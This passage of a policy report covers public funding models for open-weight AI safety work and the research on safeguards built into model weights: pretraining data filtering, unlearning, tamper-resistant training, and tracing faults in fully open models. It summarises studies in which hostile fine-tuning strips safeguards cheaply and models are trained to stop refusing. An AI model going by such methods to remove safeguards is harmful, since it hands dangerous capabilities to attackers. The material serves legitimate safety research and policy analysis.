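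Neither fund has a separate category for open-weight models. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists that fund's four priorities, which were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. UK AISI illustrated the Alignment Project with three projects, on an AI system designed to judge the reliability of information, the economics of incentives, and a more predictable way to train models. Another grant pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*.

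All four projects could help open-weight models indirectly, and researchers often use open weights for such experiments because they can inspect the models' internals. But none is mainly about stopping outsiders from removing safeguards, so it would be a mistake to count the whole £27 million as spending on open-weight security.

### Matched funding

Under matched funding, a public funder contributes only if a partner also contributes cash, equipment or services. NSF and NVIDIA contribute nearly equal amounts to OMAI, which is consistent with a one-for-one match. The Alignment Project does not require a match. Its grants cover all eligible costs, though applicants may bring other funding if they declare it.

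How much work a match adds depends on what the partner would have spent without it. Matching is appealing because £10 million of public money can seem to buy £20 million of work. But suppose a company already planned to spend £10 million on making its open model better at programming. If the government contributes another £10 million, that adds £10 million of work if the company keeps to its plan, but only £4 million if the company cuts its own spending by £6 million.

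A fixed match also draws money towards functionality, which companies already favour. A funder can correct for this by varying the ratio. It might offer £1 for each private pound spent on functionality, £4 for each pound spent on tamper resistance, and full funding for misuse research that no company wants to support. The partner's share still shows that somebody outside the hub values the result enough to pay for it.

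### Donated computing time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners, according to the agency's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

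NSF is now turning the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported in September that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money covers coordination and user support, including a single national portal. It does not cover research projects or new computing infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR still depends on others for its chips.

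A separate $100 million NSF programme will support regional computing hubs, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Neither programme is reserved for open-weight models, but both could help, because testing a safeguard properly may mean retraining a model hundreds of times in different ways, and few university departments have the machines for that.

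Companies contribute models and software as well as chips. In one NAIRR partnership, IBM offers its open models and tools, Red Hat supplies the software platform, and the Mass Open Cloud provides the data centre. *Why open source is integral to US AI research infrastructure* (Dempsey and Santhanam, 2025) describes the arrangement from the contributors' side. Donors can also gain, since a student who learns on Red Hat's platform may later ask an employer to buy it.

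Donated computing also creates costs for the recipient. When NVIDIA's cloud became available to NAIRR researchers, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a separate grant to provide IT support to the research groups using it (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*).

### What a donated hour is worth

Suppose a cloud company gives a hub 2 million hours on advanced chips. The hub could value the gift in at least four ways, shown here with illustrative prices.

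| Basis | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | 2 million hours at $4.00 | $8.0 million |
| Price a large customer would negotiate | 2 million hours at $2.50 | $5.0 million |
| Donor's extra cost, if the chips would have sat idle | 2 million hours at $0.60 | $1.2 million |
| What the hub would otherwise have bought | 800,000 hours at $2.50 | $2.0 million |

The company has good reason to announce $8 million. The negotiated price is fairer when votes or licence rights depend on the size of each partner's contribution, because another partner would have to pay that price for the same hours. For the hub's own budget, the $2 million figure matters most, because the gift frees only the money the hub would otherwise have spent. US federal grant rules cap the value of donated equipment at the market price for equipment of the same age and condition. Funders could apply the same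 principle to computing time.

A headline total can hide these differences. The UK government launched the Alignment Project with "over £15 million" and offered up to £5 million in AWS computing credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* leaves it unclear whether the total includes the credits. They were probably extra, because guidance that UK AISI issued two weeks later put the funds available for distribution at £15 million and described a compute budget separately. If the total did include them, little more than £10 million may have been cash. The launch also listed venture capital as a form of support, but investors would take a stake in return.

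Computing credits cannot pay salaries, and they often expire. A hub with $20 million in computing time and $1 million in cash could run very large experiments but would have few people to design them. Hubs should therefore report cash received, cash promised, computing hours and staff time on separate lines.

### What a leading open model costs

Training a new leading model costs far more than studying safeguards on existing ones. In August 2025, the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, called for at least one US laboratory, and preferably several, with more than 10,000 leading chips devoted to open models. Its proposal, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published by Interconnects, argued that spreading the same chips across many small projects would not produce a leading model, and that broad programmes such as NAIRR were valuable but insufficient.

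ATOM gave its estimate in chips, which we can convert into a rough budget. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, running 10,000 chips all year costs about $219 million. A hundred staff at $500,000 each per year, including overheads, add $50 million. Two years of work would cost about $540 million. This is probably too low for a leading model today, because ATOM's estimate was for models of 200 billion to 600 billion parameters or somewhat more, and the largest open-weight models now have several times as many.

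### Promising to buy a model before it exists

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to pay for it if it meets stated criteria. Hedlin proposes one for frontier open-weight models from American developers, with criteria for both performance and safety.

The payment has to be large enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Let *C* be the cost of development, *V* the revenue the developer expects from other sources, *p* the probability of meeting the criteria, and *R* the government's payment. A developer that cares only about its average return will go ahead if

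*pR* + *V* ≥ *C*, or equivalently *R* ≥ (*C* − *V*) / *p*.

If, for illustration, *C* is $500 million, *V* is $100 million and *p* is 0.4, then *R* must be at least $400 million divided by 0.4, or $1 billion. The payment is twice the development cost because the developer has a 60% chance of receiving nothing from the government. On average, the government would spend $400 million. If it made the criteria harder to meet and *p* fell to 0.2, it would have to offer $2 billion.

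The minimum payment also rises if investors have to wait for their money or developers doubt that the government will pay. If investors have to wait two years and want a return of 15% a year, the minimum in the first example rises to about $1.4 billion. If developers instead think there is a one-in-four chance that a later Congress will cancel the promise, their estimated probability of being paid falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the minimum becomes $1.33 billion. Setting the money aside in advance would therefore cost the government less than making a pledge that Congress could cancel.

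The cost also depends on how many developers enter. If three developers each have a 40% chance of qualifying and the government pays everyone who does, it should expect to spend $1.2 billion and be ready to spend $3 billion. If it pays only the first to qualify, each developer is less likely to be paid, so the prize has to be larger. Hedlin's "tens of billions" would cover dozens of payments at the illustrative price of $1 billion each.

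The hardest part of Hedlin's plan is writing the safety criteria. An agency can specify a programming score fairly easily, but tamper resistance depends on what attackers will try next. If the contract requires a model to keep refusing harmful requests after 1,000 steps of hostile retraining, developers will build models that survive 1,000 steps and may fail at 5,000. Criteria that today's methods can meet could commit the government to paying billions for capable models with weak protection, which attackers would also download. If the criteria are out of reach, *p* is close to zero and nobody will invest.

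The government could hold back half the payment for two years and release it only if independent testers still cannot defeat the safeguards for less than a stated cost. Developers would want more money to accept that risk. It would be more sensible to start by committing less money to a safeguard that works on several existing models, much as DARPA used a prize contest to encourage AI tools that repair software.

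### Lessons from a vaccine

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help supply the vaccines to low-income countries. Manufacturers received a subsidy on early doses and in return agreed to sell later doses for no more than $3.50 each.

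*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the supported countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging, but one comparison between two vaccines cannot isolate the effect of the commitment, and Kremer had been a leading advocate of such commitments.

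Two of the three vaccines, from Pfizer and GSK, were already well advanced when the commitment began, so it is better evidence that such commitments expand supply than that they encourage invention. The third, from the Serum Institute of India, did not gain World Health Organization approval until the end of 2019. Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the programme for subsidising two large companies that were already making good profits from the vaccine elsewhere.

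Vaccine makers needed factories to produce more doses, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. An AI commitment would therefore have to encourage development, where the vaccine evidence is weakest. The manufacturers were also paid only for doses that countries had asked for, so demand served as a check on quality. Downloads of a free model would be a weaker check because they are easy to inflate. Pneumococcal strains also take years to shift in response to vaccination, while an attacker can look for a way around a new safeguard the day it is released.

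### Government purchasing

A government that already buys AI can favour open-weight suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes directing public purchasing towards European open-weight developers such as Mistral, and giving applicants who propose open-source approaches priority on the EU's shared AI computers. The centre points out that public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year. Most of that goes on purchases such as roads and medicines, but even 0.1% would be €2 billion.

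Since the weights are free, developers have to charge agencies for something else, such as hosting the model, adapting it to an agency's records, or promising to fix faults within a week. These contracts can pay for the routine maintenance that research grants underfund. But if an agency downloads the model and runs it with its own staff, the developer earns nothing.

Public buyers, like private customers, will be quicker to notice that a model misreads forms than that criminals could retrain it. The centre therefore suggests that public buyers prefer products with published safety evaluations over equally capable products without them.

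The best objection to the proposal, which the centre itself raises, is that closed models will probably remain better for many tasks. A government that has to use a worse model will give its citizens a worse service. The centre therefore rejects a blanket requirement and recommends preferences in areas such as cybersecurity, public services and research, where local control has clear value. World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing could also limit overt favouritism towards domestic firms.

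Hedlin wants US agencies to give a similar preference to secure, high-performing American open-weight models when the agencies benefit from running a model themselves. If each government buys only from its own developers, each developer must spread the cost of safeguards over a smaller market.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

A government can also offer laboratories legal protection in return for open-weight models, at no cost to the treasury. Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable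 schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations.

The institute argues that developers find it hard to plan around American open models because companies release them voluntarily and irregularly. If models were released on a schedule, a hospital software firm could build on one model knowing roughly when the next would arrive. Many hosting companies could offer the same weights, and competition among them would push prices towards the cost of computing.

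A release schedule puts pressure on laboratories to release models that nobody can recall. The risk evaluation is meant to prevent dangerous releases, but its effect depends on what happens to a laboratory whose model fails. If the laboratory loses its antitrust protection, its lawyers will press the evaluators to pass the model. If it keeps the protection, a company that never wanted to release the model has a reason to fail the evaluation. Congress could weaken both incentives by requiring the laboratory to release an older or smaller model instead.

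Regular free releases from the richest laboratories could also deter investors from backing the smaller open-weight developers that Hedlin wants to support. The safe harbour would also remove some protection against collusion, so Congress should limit it to named security activities and make it expire unless renewed.

### When the funding stops

Testing tools go out of date as quickly as safeguards do. Suppose a university team uses a one-year grant to write software that checks whether a model's refusals survive retraining. Six months after the grant ends, a popular model comes out with a different internal design, and the software cannot load it. The researcher who wrote the loading code has moved to a company. Others can read the code, but nobody has the job of fixing it, so hospitals and agencies have to rely on the developer's assurances.

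The Alignment Project's terms leave little room for upkeep. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Grants do not cover equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, and the funding agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. These rules make sense for a funder that wants to limit waste.

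Researchers cannot count on a second grant. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a new round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A team that had kept a research engineer on, hoping to apply, would have had to find the salary elsewhere.

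Private funding can be just as fragile. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies backed the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute managed. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took over the fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the remaining money will go to narrowly defined research projects.

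Permanent public bodies are safer, but annual budgets still expose them to cuts. The White House asked Congress to reduce NSF's 2026 budget by 57%. Congress kept most of the money, but a hub deciding in 2025 whether to hire engineers could not have known it would. Users lose services when support falls behind. In February 2024, for example, the agency that runs the US National Vulnerability Database sharply reduced the analysis it adds to reports of software flaws, citing a growing workload and a change in support from other agencies. Most new entries then went without that analysis for months.

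Upkeep is cheap compared with research. If an engineer costs £120,000 a year, a tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for two engineers for about eleven years. Two engineers could not maintain the output of all 60 projects, so the funder would have to choose the few tools that people outside the original teams use, and review the list each year. It could also require twelve months' notice before support ends, to give users time to find another maintainer or switch tools.

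## Building protections into a model before release

Some developers publish a second, smaller model alongside an open-weight model to screen its prompts and responses, as Alibaba does with Qwen3Guard and IBM with Granite Guardian. Users can leave these filters out, so lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

Developers can build safeguards into a model at two stages. During pretraining, when a model first learns from an enormous collection of text, they can leave out material on dangerous subjects. After pretraining, they can train the model to suppress dangerous knowledge it has already acquired. Neither makes a model tamper-proof. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult.

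### What a shared hub adds

Comparing these methods fairly means training the same model more than once, which soon becomes expensive. A common rule of thumb for the number of computing operations in a training run is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens needs roughly 16,000 hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $40,000. With 70 billion weights and 5 trillion tokens, the cost rises to about $3.6 million. A fair test needs at least two such runs, one with the safeguard and one without, and together they would cost several times the Alignment Project's largest grant.

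A hub can also employ people who know which information is dangerous. A computer scientist can build a filter but may not realise that a routine methods paper matters more than a newspaper article about anthrax. National biosecurity laboratories have staff who can make that judgement and already handle sensitive material.

A hub can publish its failed experiments too, as members of Japan's LLM-jp group have agreed to do.

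### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes selected material from the training text so that the model never learns it. A careful test has five steps.

1. **Define the unwanted knowledge.** The team gathers example documents and writes test questions. "Anything about viruses" would be an easy rule to apply, but it would ruin the model for vaccine research.
2. **Screen cheaply.** A program checks every document against a list of technical terms. It keeps documents that contain fewer than two of them, which is usually the great majority.
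3. **Review the uncertain documents.** A classifier, which is a small model trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team chooses a cut-off. A strict one throws away more harmless text, and a lenient one lets more dangerous text through.
4. **Train matched models.** One model learns from the filtered text and the other from the original. The team keeps the design and the amount of training the same.
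5. **Compare them.** The team tests both models on the unwanted subject, on neighbouring subjects and on general ability. It then tampers with both and tests them again.

Even a good classifier will miss some documents. If 100,000 documents in a collection are dangerous and the filter catches 95% of them, the model is still trained on 5,000. Nobody knows how much a very large model could learn from those.

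### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) followed these steps with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, wanted to keep the models from learning biology related to weapons. They measured this with public questions that experts had written to be relevant but harmless.

The team drew its list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents and trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. The word list caught 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the main filtered models were pretrained without any of them. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, one version used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had caught, and another did not.

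Filtering took 0.83% as many computing operations as training. The team needed 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $7,200 at $2.50 an hour per chip. That is about 18% of the estimated $40,000 training bill, a much larger share than 0.83%, presumably because the chips were idle for part of the time. Still, the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a very small part of the budget for a leading model.

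The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They scored near chance on the weapons-related questions when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that models could guess without knowing any biology. This was sensible, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test.

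The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models did not regain the unwanted knowledge, while the other safeguards quickly failed. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its discharge letters will therefore not restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

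However, filtering did not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards worked against fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

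O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it, but a model could still help someone combine ten papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large model can research a subject it lacks knowledge of.

The team also reported that training a model on false information about biological threats gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, though they had expected it to protect the model better. It often raised the model's score on questions testing for the unwanted knowledge. They suspect that even false biology text helped the model guess the right answers.

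### How much protection does this buy?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model.

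Getting the data could be much harder. The harmless documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost over $200,000 to create, and assembling dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Filtering therefore seems useful against a person with a rented computer and no scientific training, but it would do far less to stop a state laboratory, which has its own experts and documents.

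A hub that filters its training data has to be careful with the documents it removes, because an attacker could easily use them to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the text they had filtered out. Projects such as OMAI and Apertus, which aim to open their training data, would need to make a similar exception for any text they filter out.

### Why gpt-oss gave a different result

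OpenAI also filtered biology from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, but with little visible effect. It reused an existing filter for hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology.

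At least three differences between the two experiments could explain this. One is that OpenAI left about half the material in the datasets it reduced, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the target material. The same fact usually appears in many documents, so a model may learn it just as well from half of them.

OpenAI also had no matched unfiltered model. If o4-mini was weaker at biology for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as its design or the rest of its training data, the comparison would hide a real effect of filtering. gpt-oss was also a much larger and more capable model, and some of OpenAI's tests involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which a model can sometimes do by reasoning from general science.

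The incomplete removal and the poor comparison seem the most likely explanations, but no one has tested them. A hub could test them by training five versions of one model with, say, none, half, 90%, 99% and all of the flagged material removed. This would cost about $200,000 at the model size used in *Deep Ignorance*. The results would show developers how thorough a filter has to be, which neither experiment did.

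OpenAI then deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. This does not show that the filtering worked, since the model might have stayed below the threshold without it.

### Later tests of filtering

Researchers repeated and extended the filtering experiments in 2026, mostly with smaller models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on language models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else.

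Rathi and Radford found the same trend in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which makes sense when only one paragraph of a long article contains the unwanted information.

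The largest model trained with word-level filtering was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was only equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of about thirty. The word-level models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

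Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as other language models predict words. Scientists usually release these models with open weights. The team, which included UK AISI staff, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost no more than $80, even for the largest model. An attacker could easily get the data for this, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

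It remains unclear whether filtering becomes harder or easier to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing it took more fine-tuning in larger models, even as a share of their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that it took a smaller share. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. The largest open-weight model in the summer of 2026 had about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so even a mild trend in either direction could make a large difference.

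### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. One widely tested method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict what comes next. RMU trains the model to produce near-random numbers for text on the unwanted subject and its usual numbers for everything else, so the model generates nonsense about that subject.

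Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for attacks. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack on a copy, measures how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If each simulated attack takes 50 steps, a round takes roughly 50 times as much computation as an ordinary training step, so developers tend to simulate short attacks.

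We can state the goal more exactly. Let *θ* be the model's weights, *U*(*θ*) its performance on useful tasks and *H*(*θ*) its performance on harmful ones. An attacker makes some modification *a*, which costs *c*(*a*) in money, time and data and produces new weights *a*(*θ*). If the attacker can afford to spend *B*, the developer wants to

maximise *U*(*θ*), subject to max *H*(*a*(*θ*)) ≤ *h* over all *a* with *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*,

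where *h* is the most harmful performance the developer will tolerate. In words, the model should be as useful as possible while staying below a set level of harm after the worst modification the attacker can afford. If 29 out of 30 affordable attacks fail, the one that succeeds determines the result.

Testers cannot try every possible modification, so they try a few and take the worst result, though an untested modification could produce a worse one. A test can therefore prove that a defence fails within a given budget, but not that it holds.

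Honest users fine-tune models with the same tools as attackers. A model that resisted all fine-tuning would be secure but of little use to a hospital that wanted to adapt it. The developer needs a model whose performance on useful tasks (*U*) improves easily with training while its performance on harmful tasks (*H*) does not. This is hard when both kinds of task draw on the same knowledge.

### How these methods held up

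Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The *International AI Safety Report* cites work that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

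Small changes to a test can change whether a defence appears to work. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes an earlier independent study of two defences, in which changing details such as the random starting point or the format of the training data overturned the original conclusions. The 2026 paper sorts fifteen defences into families, tests six of them and explains why they weaken as an attacker keeps training the model.

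A likely reason is that these methods hide knowledge without removing it. Uncovering something a model has already learned takes much less training than teaching it something new. This would explain why harmless fine-tuning also weakens these defences, and why filtering has lasted longer in direct comparisons. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing their strongest filter.

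Researchers have also used different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the effectiveness of these safeguards against real attackers as uncertain, although major developers have started to use them.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

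Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers used them during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried a simple version of this at EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps to take one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

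The researchers measured resistance by how much medical text an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens to overcome filtering alone, 150,000 to overcome RMU, and 2.09 million to overcome the new method, about 20 times as many as for filtering. The new method's advantage over filtering was only threefold in the smallest model, so the trend with model size is encouraging.

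The method did little damage to general ability. It somewhat affected biology, the nearest subject the models were meant to retain, but far less than medicine. When the attack on the two largest models was continued for longer, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than models protected only by removing whole documents. By the end, however, they were no worse than models trained with word-level filtering.

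Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens of tampering in this experiment, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. A model may learn to predict medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it knows enough facts to answer hard questions. The tampering in *Deep Ignorance* was also longer, at 305 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the model's original training text, compared with 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01%, in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. A hub that funds several teams should make them all report the same measures, including the cost in dollars and the effect on real tasks.

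### Knowledge that serves both defence and attack

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small, recognisable part of the training text. It has done little to prevent general tendencies such as using abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, and may even need examples of abuse to recognise and avoid it.

Cybersecurity poses a different difficulty because someone who repairs a flaw in a program has to understand how an attacker would exploit it. *MiST* (2026) describes selecting blog posts to train a cybersecurity model, keeping those with concrete accounts of threats and attackers' behaviour and rejecting high-level or purely defensive commentary. A misuse filter might well have removed the concrete accounts and kept the commentary.

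Removing documents about attacks might not help much. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, it improved only slightly. Most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly and misusing tools. This suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from skill at programming and long tasks, which developers are trying to improve. Open models have become much better at both since 2025, and GLM 5.3 can now turn published security fixes into attacks. Spending much public money on filtering cybersecurity text would be unwise until a matched experiment shows that it reduces a model's ability to attack real software.

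Roland and colleagues propose separating some of this knowledge instead of discarding it. They add small modules to a model and direct most of what it learns about each sensitive subject into its own module. They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. One training run could replace the five needed to produce separately filtered models, at about a fifth of the cost.

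A hub could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and give the full version to vetted vaccine laboratories. It would have to delete the module from the public files, because users could turn a disabled module back on. The hub would also need to protect the full version strongly, since one leak would make it permanently available. The evidence for cybersecurity is still weak, because Roland and colleagues trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

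Someone also has to decide which knowledge is unwanted. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, warns that the same filters can remove information about historical events or political viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. The risk is greater for a government hub than for a company, because a ministry may have political reasons to widen the definition of unwanted knowledge. The hub should publish its categories and the reasons for them, label every filtered dataset, and let outside scientists challenge a decision. It can do this without publishing the dangerous documents.

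### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, grouped by the stage of a model's life at which they arise. They do not rank the problems by cost, so the last column is this report's judgement, based on the work each group involves.

| Stage | Open problems | Need for public-scale resources |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to extend it to more languages, media and larger models; how abilities emerge from harmless-looking data | High, because answers require repeated pretraining |
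| Training methods | More durable unlearning; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information they retrieve | Moderate; early work fits a grant, but methods used during pretraining cost more |
| Tampering tests | Rigorous shared benchmarks; choosing worst-case modifications; finding which attacks and defences matter; testing thousands of models | High for large comparisons and continuous testing |
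| Staged deployment | Protecting the parts of a model held back from users; making split models faster and cheaper; whether special hardware or encryption is practical | Low at first, higher for trials with large models |
| Provenance | Watermarks that survive modification; tracing models' ancestry at scale; proving how a developer trained a model | High for tracing all public models, otherwise low |

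Companies are unlikely to solve many of these problems without help. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded models from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, one described testing the model under tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. The developers may have done work they did not report, but these results are consistent with developers giving tamper resistance the lowest priority when no customer pays for it.

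The three training-data problems are the strongest candidates for a hub's computing budget. A university team can find a better filter using small models, as Rathi and Radford did, but it cannot test whether the filter still works at 70 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* relied on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Maiwald and colleagues also used Isambard.

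Large comparisons of attacks and defences come next. Testing fifteen defences against nine kinds of tampering at five model sizes takes 675 tests, and more if tests are repeated to check whether the results were due to chance. Each test may be cheap, but someone has to run them all in the same way and add new defences as they appear. Ordinary grants are better suited to work on watermarks or on changing a model's beliefs, which can begin on a few rented chips.

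## Making open models dependable and useful

If a hospital has only a model's weights and finds that the model misreads dosages, it can do little more than confirm the error and train the model further on its own letters, which may not fix it. Finding the cause requires the training data, and correcting the cause also requires the training code and enough computers to run it. A hub can keep all of these in one place, with staff who know how to use them.

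| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Keep an exact version for years | The weights, plus the small files and software that run with them |
| Check that an adapted model still works | The weights of both versions and a fixed set of tests |
| Study a model's internals | The weights and enough computers to run them |
| Find the training stage at which an error appeared | Saved copies of the model from each stage |
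| Find the examples that caused the error | The training data |
| Correct the data and retrain | The training data, the code and the copy saved before the faulty stage |

Outsiders can trace an error to its source and retrain only if the model is fully open. Otherwise they have to ask the developer.

### From a user's report to a new release

A new version of a publicly funded model might help with some harmful requests that the previous version refused. Something similar happened during the training of OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from Ai2. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes how it traced and reduced the problem.

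The hub's staff would first repeat the clinic's requests on both versions, because the fault may not be in the weights. Ai2's *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models* reports that some early OLMo 2 models had a faulty tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. The tests can also be wrong. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* notes that two earlier models' safety scores improved after Ai2 found a bug in its testing software.

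If the fault is real, the staff look for the stage that introduced it. After pretraining, developers typically train a model to imitate sample answers, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a program can mark. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released copies of their models from every stage, along with the data and code. The staff can try the clinic's requests on each copy and find the earliest one that refuses them.

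In Goodfire's case, the harmful behaviour appeared while the model was learning from pairs of answers. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B, whose safety-related values became stronger when it imitated sample answers and weaker when it learned from pairs. They predicted much of this change from the data alone (a correlation of 0.74), so a hub might catch some faults before paying for a training run.

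Goodfire used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal numbers, to identify the training pairs it suspected of causing the harmful behaviour. After it removed those pairs and repeated the training, the behaviour became significantly less common.

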